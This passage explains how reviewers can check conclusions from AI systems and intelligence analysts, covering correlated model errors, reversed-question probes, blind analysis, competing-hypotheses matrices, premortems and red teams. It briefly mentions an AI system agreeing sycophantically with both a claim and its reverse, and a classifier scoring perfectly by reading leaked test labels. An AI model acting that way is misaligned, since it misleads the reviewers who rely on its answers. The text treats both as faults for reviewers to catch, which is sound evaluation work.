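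Models made by the same company had more errors in common. On the larger set, where the researchers had information about architecture, sharing an architecture had a similar effect. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A reviewer who consults the best model from each of two companies may therefore get answers that are less independent than those of two weaker models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

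These percentages probably overstate how much the models share. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two accurate models that both answer correctly will seem to have made the same mistake. The first problem matters less to a reviewer, because two models that give the same plausible wrong answer are just as misleading whatever the cause.

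The 60% leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not the r in the formula. A third test comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' differences from a human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, they used a statistical model to estimate a correlation of about 0.65, so five such models would count as about 1.4 independent ones. The 0.65 is also likely to be somewhat high, because whenever the human rating was off, both models appeared to make the same error.

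Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so an answer they agree on has a 2% chance of being wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of the questions, rather than the 4% expected under independence, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right on 72% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 7.2%, so an agreed answer has a 9% chance of being wrong. Agreement is still useful, but a reviewer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

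### Five probes, from reading to rerunning

Calculations like these can show that a result deserves suspicion, but not what is wrong with it. A reviewer can look for the fault with five probes. The first two require only reading and may make the others unnecessary.

The reviewer starts by opening the earliest document behind each claim, finding the relevant passage, and checking that it supports the claim as worded. Even an accurate summary can omit important details. In the late nineteenth century, many biologists relied on W. O. Focke's large survey of plant crossing, which reported that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical relationships" among his crosses. Fisher doubted that any reader could have guessed from this that the relationships were exact ratios such as 3:1. He blamed such compilations for helping to hide Mendel's discovery and concluded that nothing could replace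 a careful examination of the original papers.

Once the claims have sources, the reviewer counts the independent origins. Ten articles that retell one interview count as one origin. For example, outlets around the world repeated a single CNN investigation in their coverage of the false report about the Chinese ship, so an AI system that lists eight of those articles as support has found only one source. Even separate origins may share an informant, or an opponent may have planted the same story in several places, a possibility the next section considers.

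Next, the reviewer reverses the question's framing, either by asking for evidence that the warehouse holds only furniture or by asking "Is the warehouse free of missiles?" in a new conversation. If the system agrees with both the original and reversed versions, at least one answer is wrong. Sycophancy can cause this, and so can a tendency to answer "yes" to every question.

A single reversed question can be more informative than many repetitions. After 20 unanimous "yes" answers in the warehouse example, the claim had a 93% probability of being true, and the system had a 14% chance of being stuck. Suppose a working system also says "yes" to a reversed question 90% of the time when the reversed claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If the system answers "no", it isn't stuck, and the probability of the original claim rises to nearly 100%. If it answers "yes", the chance it is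 stuck rises to 45%, and the probability of the original claim falls to 77%.

The reviewer can also remove the key evidence and run the analysis again. If a system concludes from a manifest that a ship carries centrifuge parts, it should become less certain without the manifest. A system that is just as confident in the same answer must be using something else, perhaps a news story, the wording of the question or something from its training. This test also needs a new conversation, because the manifest may still be in the text of the old one.

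A test of a suspicious result can easily leave the real cause in place. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to add numbers, pawing the ground until he reached the sum. Critics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, so they asked the trainer to leave the room. The horse still got most of the sums right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and the horse failed. Klein and Roodman explain in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that the horse had been reading cues the onlookers did not know they were giving. The first test had failed to stop this because it removed only the trainer and left several other people who knew the answer.

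The last probe is to run a case with a known answer, preferably one with nothing to find. Oser describes an invented physics student named Igor, who looks for a new particle in about 2,500 events. He discards events using limits on ten measured quantities, and simulations suggest setting each limit near 0.9. Igor tries values between 0.88 and 0.92 and keeps whichever makes the signal clearest. To test this method, his supervisor applies it to 1,000 simulated data sets that contain no particle. A strong false signal appears in 4.5% of them, instead of the expected 0.2%. Each adjustment looks harmless, and Igor's own data can't reveal the problem because nobody knows whether they contain a particle.

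To test the classifier, the reviewer could reverse ten labels in the scoring file and run the test again. An accurate classifier without access to the labels would now disagree with those ten. If the classifier agrees with the altered labels, it must be able to read them. Disagreement would show that it isn't reading the scoring file, but the test data could still have leaked into its training, so the reviewer should also try newly collected messages.

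### Most clean results are right

A developer whose classifier earned a perfect score may reasonably object to this scrutiny, since most clean results come from good work. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 tests have a leak and always produce a perfect score, and that 30% of the other 950 produce one because they are short and easy. Of the 335 perfect scores, 285 (85%) are sound. A perfect score in this group justifies asking a few questions, but it is weak evidence for accusing anyone of a leak.

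Reviewers who check only the results that surprise them introduce a bias of their own. Suppose that 20 out of 100 analyses contain an error, and that half of the errors push the result towards what the analysts expect and half push it away. If the analysts look for errors only in unexpected results, they may correct the ten that push it away. That halves the number of errors, but the ten that remain all push results towards what the analysts expect. Checking only the results that fit expectations too well would create the opposite bias.

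Mendel seems to have checked his results in this uneven way at least once. In one of his tests for pure plants, he found 40 among 100 where he expected about 33. Chance could easily have produced that deviation, but according to Fisher, it was the only ratio Mendel repeated an experiment to verify. The second trial gave 35. To his credit, Mendel reported both trials, but he did not repeat experiments to check the results that matched his expectations.

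In 1915, Albert Einstein and W. J. de Haas measured a ratio between the magnetism of iron and the angular momentum of its electrons. Theory at the time predicted a value of 1 in the units they used, and they obtained 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Oser says they knew about the experiment's many difficulties, such as stray magnetic fields, but thought these were under control once their result agreed with the theory. As later researchers kept reducing the errors, their measurements converged on 2.

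Klein and Roodman looked for a similar pattern in measurements of four particle properties. New measurements tended to fall closer to the previously published average than to the value physicists eventually accepted. The χ² was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the final ones, with about 83 degrees of freedom in each case. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and point out that experimenters who used the same technique may have shared its faults. They also selected the four properties themselves, so the evidence suggests bias but does not prove it.

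A better answer to the objection is to choose the checks before knowing the result. In *Blind analysis* (2015), an article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend this method to researchers in other fields. In a blind analysis, a colleague or a computer program changes the data values, the labels or both, leaving enough of their structure for the analysts to find mistakes. Before seeing the real result, the analysts choose their methods, correct their programs and agree to publish whatever emerges. They can run more analyses afterwards, but should label these "post-blind".

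This idea was in use before it had a name. In 1932, the physicist Frank Dunnington wanted to measure the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to build part of the apparatus at an angle close to 340 degrees and not to tell him the exact figure. Dunnington needed the exact angle to calculate his answer, so without it he could not steer his corrections towards a value he liked. He measured the angle only after he had finished the analysis.

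Blinding has occasionally changed a conclusion. In the early 1980s, William Fairbank and his colleagues reported electric charges one-third the size of an electron's on small metal spheres, which would have been an important discovery. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding random numbers, unknown to the team, to the measured charges and subtracting them only after the analysis was complete. Oser reports that when the team did this with new data, the fractional charges did not appear.

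A reviewer of AI outputs can do something similar. If a system has assessed the cargo of 40 ships, for example, a colleague can shuffle the verdicts so that the reviewer doesn't know which belongs to which ship. The reviewer then checks whether each manifest is current, looks for ships entered twice, and decides which records are too poor to use. The colleague restores the original order only after the reviewer has written down these decisions. Reviewers can also follow Oser's advice to physicists, which is to list every check they would make after an absurd result and make all of them before seeing the answer. If there are too many outputs to check this thoroughly, the reviewer can choose some at random, as a later section describes.

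Having two teams analyse the same data does not provide the same protection. Oser asks what happens if the first team is wrong and the second stops when it gets the same answer. This could also happen with two AI models if an analyst keeps rewording the question for the second until its answer matches the first model's. The analyst should decide on the wording, and how many times to ask, before seeing either answer.

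According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, blinding needs at least two people, because one must hide the outcome from the other. It can also slow the work, though Oser considers that partly a benefit, since people who can't patch mistakes later take more care to find them early. Blinding doesn't correct faulty instruments or a forged manifest. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work when a person has to inspect each event to decide whether it counts. That limitation may be serious for intelligence analysis, where reading a report usually reveals what its author concluded.

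It is also unclear how much blinding improves conclusions in general. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that researchers should test whether blinding and other measures against confirmation bias work, instead of assuming that they do.

Sometimes the result looks absurd once the analysts see it, perhaps because they forgot a necessary correction. They don't have to publish a number they know is wrong. Oser recommends that they disclose the blind answer and their reason for rejecting it alongside the corrected answer, so that readers can judge whether the correction was justified or merely convenient.

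## Comparing rival explanations of a machine's conclusion

A reviewer who finds a result suspicious still has to work out what else could explain it. Intelligence agencies use written, step-by-step procedures for this, called structured analytic techniques, which expose an analyst's reasoning to challenge. The techniques were optional until a 2004 US law made them mandatory, after the attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed intelligence failures, according to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

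Three of these techniques suit the conclusions of AI systems. In a key assumptions check, reviewers examine the assumptions behind a conclusion. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they score how well the evidence fits each of several explanations. In a premortem, they suppose that acting on the conclusion has gone badly and ask why. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) separates quick techniques for everyday use from deliberate ones that can take several hours, and lists ACH among the more complex techniques.

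An invented case, similar to the false report about the Chinese ship, can show how they work. An AI system searches shipping and intelligence records and reports that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts for a nuclear weapons program. A commander has a day to decide whether to board.

### Key assumptions check

The check starts from the conclusion, written as one sentence, and the records behind it. The reviewers list everything that has to be true for the conclusion to follow, including things nobody wrote down. For the cargo alert, the list might contain these assumptions:

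- The manifest is the latest version.
- "High-speed rotors" on the manifest means centrifuge rotors.
- The intercepted call that the AI summary cites is about this ship.
- The company named as the buyer will be the one using the goods.

For each assumption, the reviewers ask why they believe it, when it might fail, and what would be left of the conclusion if it did. For instance, if the call is about another ship, little supports the conclusion except an ambiguous word. The reviewers then list the few assumptions that are both doubtful and essential, and assign someone to check each one.

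The check often fails because people who share an assumption don't notice it. Inviting someone from outside the team helps, since people also tend to see bias in others but not in themselves. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017) calls this tendency the "bias blind spot". The check also commonly fails when the team lists so many safe assumptions, such as that the ship exists, that it has no time left for the dangerous ones.

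An AI system may have treated two companies with similar names as one without telling the user. A reviewer can ask it to list its assumptions, but the list may be a plausible guess that has little to do with how it reached the answer, so opening the records is safer.

### The eight steps of ACH

Richards Heuer, who developed several of these techniques for US intelligence, described ACH in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). To counter confirmation bias, he had analysts take one piece of evidence at a time and compare it with every explanation. The version that Mandel and colleagues tested has eight steps:

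1. List all the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and score how consistent they are, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative scores in each column.
6. Test whether the result would change if a few critical items meant something else.
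7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

If r_ij is the score of evidence i under hypothesis j, the total for that hypothesis is

inconsistency_j = Σ min(r_ij, 0)

The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely. Positive scores do not count at all.

### A matrix for the cargo alert

The reviewers consider four explanations for the alert. It may be true. Ordinary goods may have matched an ambiguous description. Somebody may have falsified the manifest to make an innocent ship look guilty. Or the system may have joined unrelated records.

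| Evidence (invented) | Alert is true | Ordinary goods | Falsified manifest | Unrelated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI summary says the cargo is centrifuge parts | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The manifest lists "high-speed rotors" | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| In an intercepted call, someone mentions rotors for a "special customer" | +2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| The buyer makes dairy machinery and orders rotors every year | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
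| The manifest and the call record carry the same ship registration number | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** | **−1** |

The AI summary gets the same score in every column. All four hypotheses would explain why the system raised the alert, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1. In the screening example at the start, a flag multiplied the odds of forbidden cargo by 18, but that compared ships carrying it with all innocent ships, most of which the tool never flagged. Here the reviewers already know that the tool flagged this ship. The system also drew its summary from the manifest and the call, so scoring all three as separate evidence counts the same records twice. The reviewers can delete the summary's row at step 4.

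On these scores, the falsified manifest ranks first and the true alert last. But the true alert ranks last only because of the buyer's history. If the dairy company is a front for a weapons program, its yearly orders are expected, so the −2 becomes 0 and the true alert ties for first. The matrix therefore does not rule out the alert, but it shows which record the reviewers need to check.

The next item to collect is the manufacturer's order record for the rotors, which neither the ship's crew nor the buyer controls. The specifications should suit a centrifuge if the alert is true and a milk separator if the goods are ordinary. If somebody falsified the manifest, the manufacturer may have no such order. The record would not distinguish the ordinary-goods explanation from the unrelated-records explanation very well, but neither would justify boarding the ship, so the commander can leave that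 question open for now.

### Deception as a hypothesis

The explanation that the manifest was falsified did well partly because hardly anything the reviewers find is inconsistent with it. A skilled forger could have chosen a ship with a believable buyer, staged a phone call and copied the registration number. A method that counts only inconsistencies favours explanations that fit almost any evidence.

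Base rates partly correct for this, but ACH has no step that uses them. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the manifest was forged as it is if the goods were ordinary, but ordinary goods were 50 times as common as forgeries among past false alerts. The odds of forgery against ordinary goods are then 2 × 1/50, or 1 to 25.

That figure may be misleading because it excludes undetected forgeries and because forgery is more likely during a war in which an opponent would gain from a wrongful boarding. The reviewers should ask who could have altered the record, what they would gain, and whether they knew an AI system would read it.

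The reviewers should also make the deception hypothesis specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "Somebody is deceiving us" fits any evidence, but "somebody changed the shipping company's copy after the ship sailed" implies that the loading port's copy lists different goods, which the reviewers can check with the port. They should specify what the deception is supposed to hide, too. If smugglers falsified the manifest to conceal real centrifuge parts, the alert is true and the case belongs in the first column.

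### Supporting evidence that ACH ignores

Mandel and colleagues use an example to show the effect of ACH ignoring positive scores. One hypothesis scores +2 on four pieces of evidence and −2 on a fifth. Another scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because −1 is closer to zero than −2.

Bayes' rule can give the opposite answer. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the first hypothesis gives each of the four supporting items a 90% chance of appearing and the fifth a 5% chance. The second gives the five items chances of 50%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 20%. If the items are independent, the probabilities of all the evidence together are

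first hypothesis: 0.9^4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033

second hypothesis: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.018

With equal prior odds, the first hypothesis is almost twice as likely as the second, because it made four good predictions and one bad one, while the second predicted hardly anything.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH's rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it, since one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Intelligence hypotheses are mostly about particular cases, such as what one ship is carrying, and a single conflicting fact seldom refutes them. The rule still has some merit, because people easily mistake evidence that fits every hypothesis for support for their own. But comparing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis solves that problem without discarding anything.

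*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a version of ACH in a 2013 British defence manual, which tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score the answer, and add up all the scores. That is the right question for applying Bayes' rule, but the rule multiplies probabilities, and adding up coarse scores is only a rough substitute. The manual's method also differs from Heuer's, although both are called ACH.

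### An experiment with 50 British analysts

The papers by Dhami et al. and Mandel et al. report on the same experiment, so they count as one test. The participants were 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organization, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to use ACH after a half-day course. The other half had not yet taken the course and could work as they liked.

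Everyone had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common twelve features, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe. They also knew which features the man had. By Bayes' rule, treating the features as independent, he had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda, 31% to the Dengo, 15% to the Bango and 8% to the Acanda.

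Analysts chose the Conda at about the same rate with ACH (9 of 25, or 36%) as without it (8 of the 24 who gave an answer, or 33%). Because the groups were so small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

The task was also hard for ACH because the right answer depends on the sizes of the tribes. On the twelve features alone, the Acanda are slightly more likely, at 36% to the Conda's 33%. The Conda are more likely overall only because there are six times as many of them. An analyst who weighed every feature perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would therefore have chosen the wrong tribe. Only 12% of the ACH group used those sizes, compared with 52% of the others. The possible explanations for a real cargo alert also differ greatly in how common they are, which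 weakens any objection that the test was unfair to ACH.

The written answers show how the analysts used the technique:

| Number of analysts who did this | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
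| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgements | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The smaller groups in the last column include only analysts whose written work allowed a comparison.)

ACH seems to have made people more thorough but less consistent. Most of them did not follow it. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, while 19 added up evidence on both sides, which the researchers consider the better strategy because it loses less information. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, and is weaker evidence of how well the method would work if people followed every step.

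The analysts also stated a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The stated probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than if they had written 25% for every tribe, which would have given an average error of 13.5 points.

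ACH did help analysts with one part of the task, rating how useful each feature was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Among those other analysts, better ratings went with more accurate probabilities, but this was not so in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH keeps people focused on single pieces of evidence and gives them a poor rule for combining them, though they had not predicted this result and want others to replicate it.

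Adjusting and averaging the analysts' answers improved accuracy more than the technique did. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100%. Adjusting all 50 analysts' answers this way reduced their average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers reduced it to 9. Averaging groups of only three analysts produced most of the gain from averaging. Some of this improvement is mechanical, since random answers also had much smaller errors after averaging. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen with random answers.

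### Other tests of ACH

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether ACH helps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a comparison published in 2000 by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, in which ACH did significantly better than less formal approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants were less biased to begin with, so ACH had less to correct. The study had 24 participants in total, so neither finding is very secure.

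An experiment tested the Cabinet Office's own version of ACH, which it has taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias, or on how many gave undue weight to evidence because of the order they saw it in. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor. That is another reason to give deception its own column, where reviewers can compare it with the alternatives instead of letting it influence every score.

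None of these experiments shows whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. In the tribe task, the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so nearly everyone listed them. A reviewer of an AI output usually has no such list. Having to fill another column could prompt the reviewer to consider, for example, that the system may have joined unrelated records, even if the resulting scores are unreliable.

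### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for plans, so the group needs a plan to start with, such as a draft order to board the ship. The person leading the exercise asks everyone to imagine that the boarding has happened and was a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they run out, so that junior people contribute as much as senior ones. The group picks the most serious reasons and decides what to check or change.

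For the cargo alert, the reasons for failure might include an outdated manifest, a second ship with a similar name, or a crew that fired on the boarding party. The last has nothing to do with whether the alert is true. A premortem and ACH can find different problems because a premortem covers the whole decision, while ACH covers only the explanation for the alert. People also find it easier to say that a plan might fail when the leader has asked everyone to assume it did.

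Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. This would help an overconfident team, but could make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

A premortem usually fails in one of two ways. The group can list so many unlikely reasons for failure that it loses sight of the few that matter. Or it can produce a good list after the decision is effectively final, so nobody acts on it. Holding the premortem before the boarding party leaves and assigning each serious reason to a named person make both failures less likely.

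### Noise, bias and the audit trail

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticize the techniques for treating bias as if it ran in only one direction, and for adding noise, meaning random variation between judgements that ought to agree. Mandel and colleagues show how ACH can add noise even when analysts agree about the evidence. Three analysts think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them score A at −5. But they differ on how strong an inconsistency must be to earn a −2, so their scores for B are −6, −5 and −3. One analyst therefore ranks A first, one has a tie, and one ranks B first. (The paper gives the first and last rankings the other way round, but this is the order that its scores produce.)

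Noise matters because a technique can reduce bias and still make judgements worse. For a numerical estimate,

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose analysts overestimate a probability by 10 points on average, and their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average squared error is 100 + 100, or 200. If a technique cuts the bias to 5 points but raises the standard deviation to 15, the average squared error rises to 25 + 225, or 250.

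A correction can also push confidence in the wrong direction. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so a technique that made them more cautious would have increased their errors. Users of AI tools may have the opposite problem, since people in the experiments described earlier became overconfident after seeing a chatbot's answers. A team should measure whether its own judgments are overconfident or underconfident before choosing a remedy.

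Agencies have seldom done this kind of measurement. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) offers its techniques as ways to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. It calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cites no evidence for this. They say that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and that trainers often said there was nothing to lose by using them. In the tribe experiment, ACH may have reduced accuracy, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

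Defenders also value the written record. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends ACH for controversial issues "when analysts want to leave an audit trail" showing what they considered and how they reached their judgement. This argument doesn't depend on ACH making the analyst more accurate. If the cargo analyst had filled in a matrix, an officer planning the boarding could see that the case against the alert rested on the buyer's history, and could phone someone who knew the company.

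A record can also mislead. Kardos and Dexter warn of "defensive decision making", in which people choose what they can most easily defend instead of what is best, and a neat matrix is easy to defend. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so those matrices were a poor guide to how they had decided. But the researchers could see the mismatch only because the analysts had written their scores down.

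## Devil's advocates and red teams in intelligence and the military

Structured techniques usually have people criticize their own conclusions. Armies and intelligence agencies have also tried giving that job to someone else. People tend to call all such arrangements "red teaming", but the arrangements differ in what the challengers do, what they can see and what they produce.

### Four ways to organize a challenge

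The simplest arrangement is a devil's advocate, a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which once had an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. An organization can also have two teams answer the same question, keep a standing unit that writes alternative analysis, or ask a group to play the opponent.

| Form | Task | Access it needs | Product |
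|---|---|---|---|
| Single devil's advocate | Argue that the prevailing judgement is wrong | The draft and the evidence behind it | A critique, spoken or written |
| Two competing teams | Answer the same question separately | The same raw material for both | Two assessments that readers can compare |
| Standing unit for alternative analysis | Look for neglected explanations, often on its own initiative | Reporting from across the organization | Short papers for senior officials |
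| Red team that plays the opponent | Work out what an adversary would do | The plan, and knowledge of the adversary | Moves in a wargame, or a list of weaknesses |

With the false report about the Chinese ship, a devil's advocate would have argued that the cargo was harmless, and a second team would have read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer. A standing unit might have asked why an opponent would ship weapons parts so openly. People playing the Chinese side would have worked out how China might respond to a boarding, which matters a great deal but would not have revealed that the cargo was misidentified.

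The meaning of "red team" varies. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, an account of a book by Micah Zenko, distinguishes a red team, which takes the adversary's perspective, from a "B team", which develops a competing analysis from the policymaker's own perspective. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, uses the term more broadly. She served on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and describes the team's work as "an internal audit of thought".

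The difference affects which mistakes a team can find. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* describes a wargame in which the side playing the enemy hit an amphibious fleet with missiles from shore, air and sea, and the ships never reached the invasion beaches. Such a game tests how a plan holds up against an opponent. But as Gerber points out, a plan can do well in a wargame and still depend on a false assumption, such as one about how well an allied army will fight.

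### Israel's review unit after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had seen their forces gathering, but its analysts believed a theory, known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The analysts could therefore explain the build-up as an exercise.

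After the Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for something like "the opposite is more likely". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, writes that the unit's experienced officers criticize the research division's papers and write their own on developments that nobody else expects. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticize can't block the memos.

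This gives the unit more independence and better access than most devil's advocates have. However, Kuperwasser had helped to run the arrangement he describes, and he does not report how often it improved a judgement.

### Team B and the choice of critics

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write their own estimates of Soviet strategic forces to compete with the agency's. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims using classified material. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

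That was a reasonable thing to examine, but the organizers had deliberately picked people who already took a more alarming view of the Soviet Union. Some of the panel's reasoning was also very hard to disprove. For example, the panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Its conclusions soon leaked, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, used them in their campaign.

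The choice of members also weakens the panel's verdict as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a panel would report a greater threat 95% of the time if the threat were greater, and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio of its verdict is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of a greater threat from 50% to only 54%. A reader would learn more from checking the panel's individual arguments than from knowing that it disagreed with the CIA.

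### The Red Cell and the duty to consider alternatives

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, created a standing unit called the Red Cell to think about what other analysts might be missing. It writes short, deliberately speculative papers. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, the unit considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The unit doesn't claim that the scenarios in such papers are likely, so a reader can't judge it by how often they come true.

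The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured techniques mandatory. It requires the director of national intelligence to set up a process and make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, also called "red-team analysis" in the act, of their products. The requirement applies "as appropriate", which leaves agencies to decide when a product needs such analysis.

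Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also sets the terms for likelihood and confidence described earlier, applies the duty to individual products. Under the directive, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. An analyst can do all of this without anyone independent reading the evidence.

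### The US Army's red team school

The US Army's interest in red teams grew out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Gerber, planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to anticipate the insurgency and the sectarian violence. In 2004, the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach planners to recognize their biases and challenge assumptions. Within a decade, many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field, had their own red teams.

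In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a doctrine note on command red teams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* summarizes the note as advice to have independent experts critique operations during planning. According to the article, organizations rarely ask for this kind of criticism, in the military or elsewhere.

The school closed in 2021, and Gerber says the Army named no successor. Oren (2026) says in *Maximize Your Returns*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, that the Army cut off the school's funding in October 2021 and moved the $2.5 million to other priorities. But the *Forbes* article he cites for this is from October 2020 and reports that the Army was moving to close the school, so the decision probably came a year earlier than he suggests.

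Gerber attributes the decline to a lack of time and money and a dislike of being challenged. Many commands kept "red cells", which imitate the enemy, but gave up the teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. This may be because an officer can play the enemy well without telling a commander that the commander's assumptions are wrong.

### Israel's warnings in 2023

Israel's review unit, created after the surprise attack of 1973, still existed in 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head wrote papers in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that disputed the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. The papers reportedly did not predict a mass invasion, so even a reader who accepted them might not have sent more troops to the Gaza border.

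In February 2025, the Israeli army published findings from its own inquiry, which concluded that intelligence officers had misunderstood Hamas for years. They had believed the group preferred relative calm and had dismissed a large-scale invasion as unrealistic.

Some of the evidence against that view was very specific. Bergman and Goldman (2023) reported in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed plan for the attack. In July 2023, nearly three months before the attack, an analyst at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst knew the raw material and believed her warning; she was not acting as a devil's advocate.

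So Israel had both an official dissenter and a sincere one, and neither changed the settled view. It is harder to say whether the review unit is useful overall, because if one of its papers had prevented an earlier surprise, there would have been no disaster and no inquiry to record the success. The case does show that a unit with direct access to senior officials can still fail if those officials are free to read its papers and carry on as before.

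### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Experiments suggest that organized disagreement improves group decisions, though it also has drawbacks for the group. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups work on a business problem in one of three ways. Some groups talked until they agreed. In others, half the members made a proposal and the other half acted as devil's advocates, criticizing it without offering an alternative. The remaining groups used "dialectical inquiry", in which the second half wrote a rival proposal from opposite assumptions before the two halves debated.

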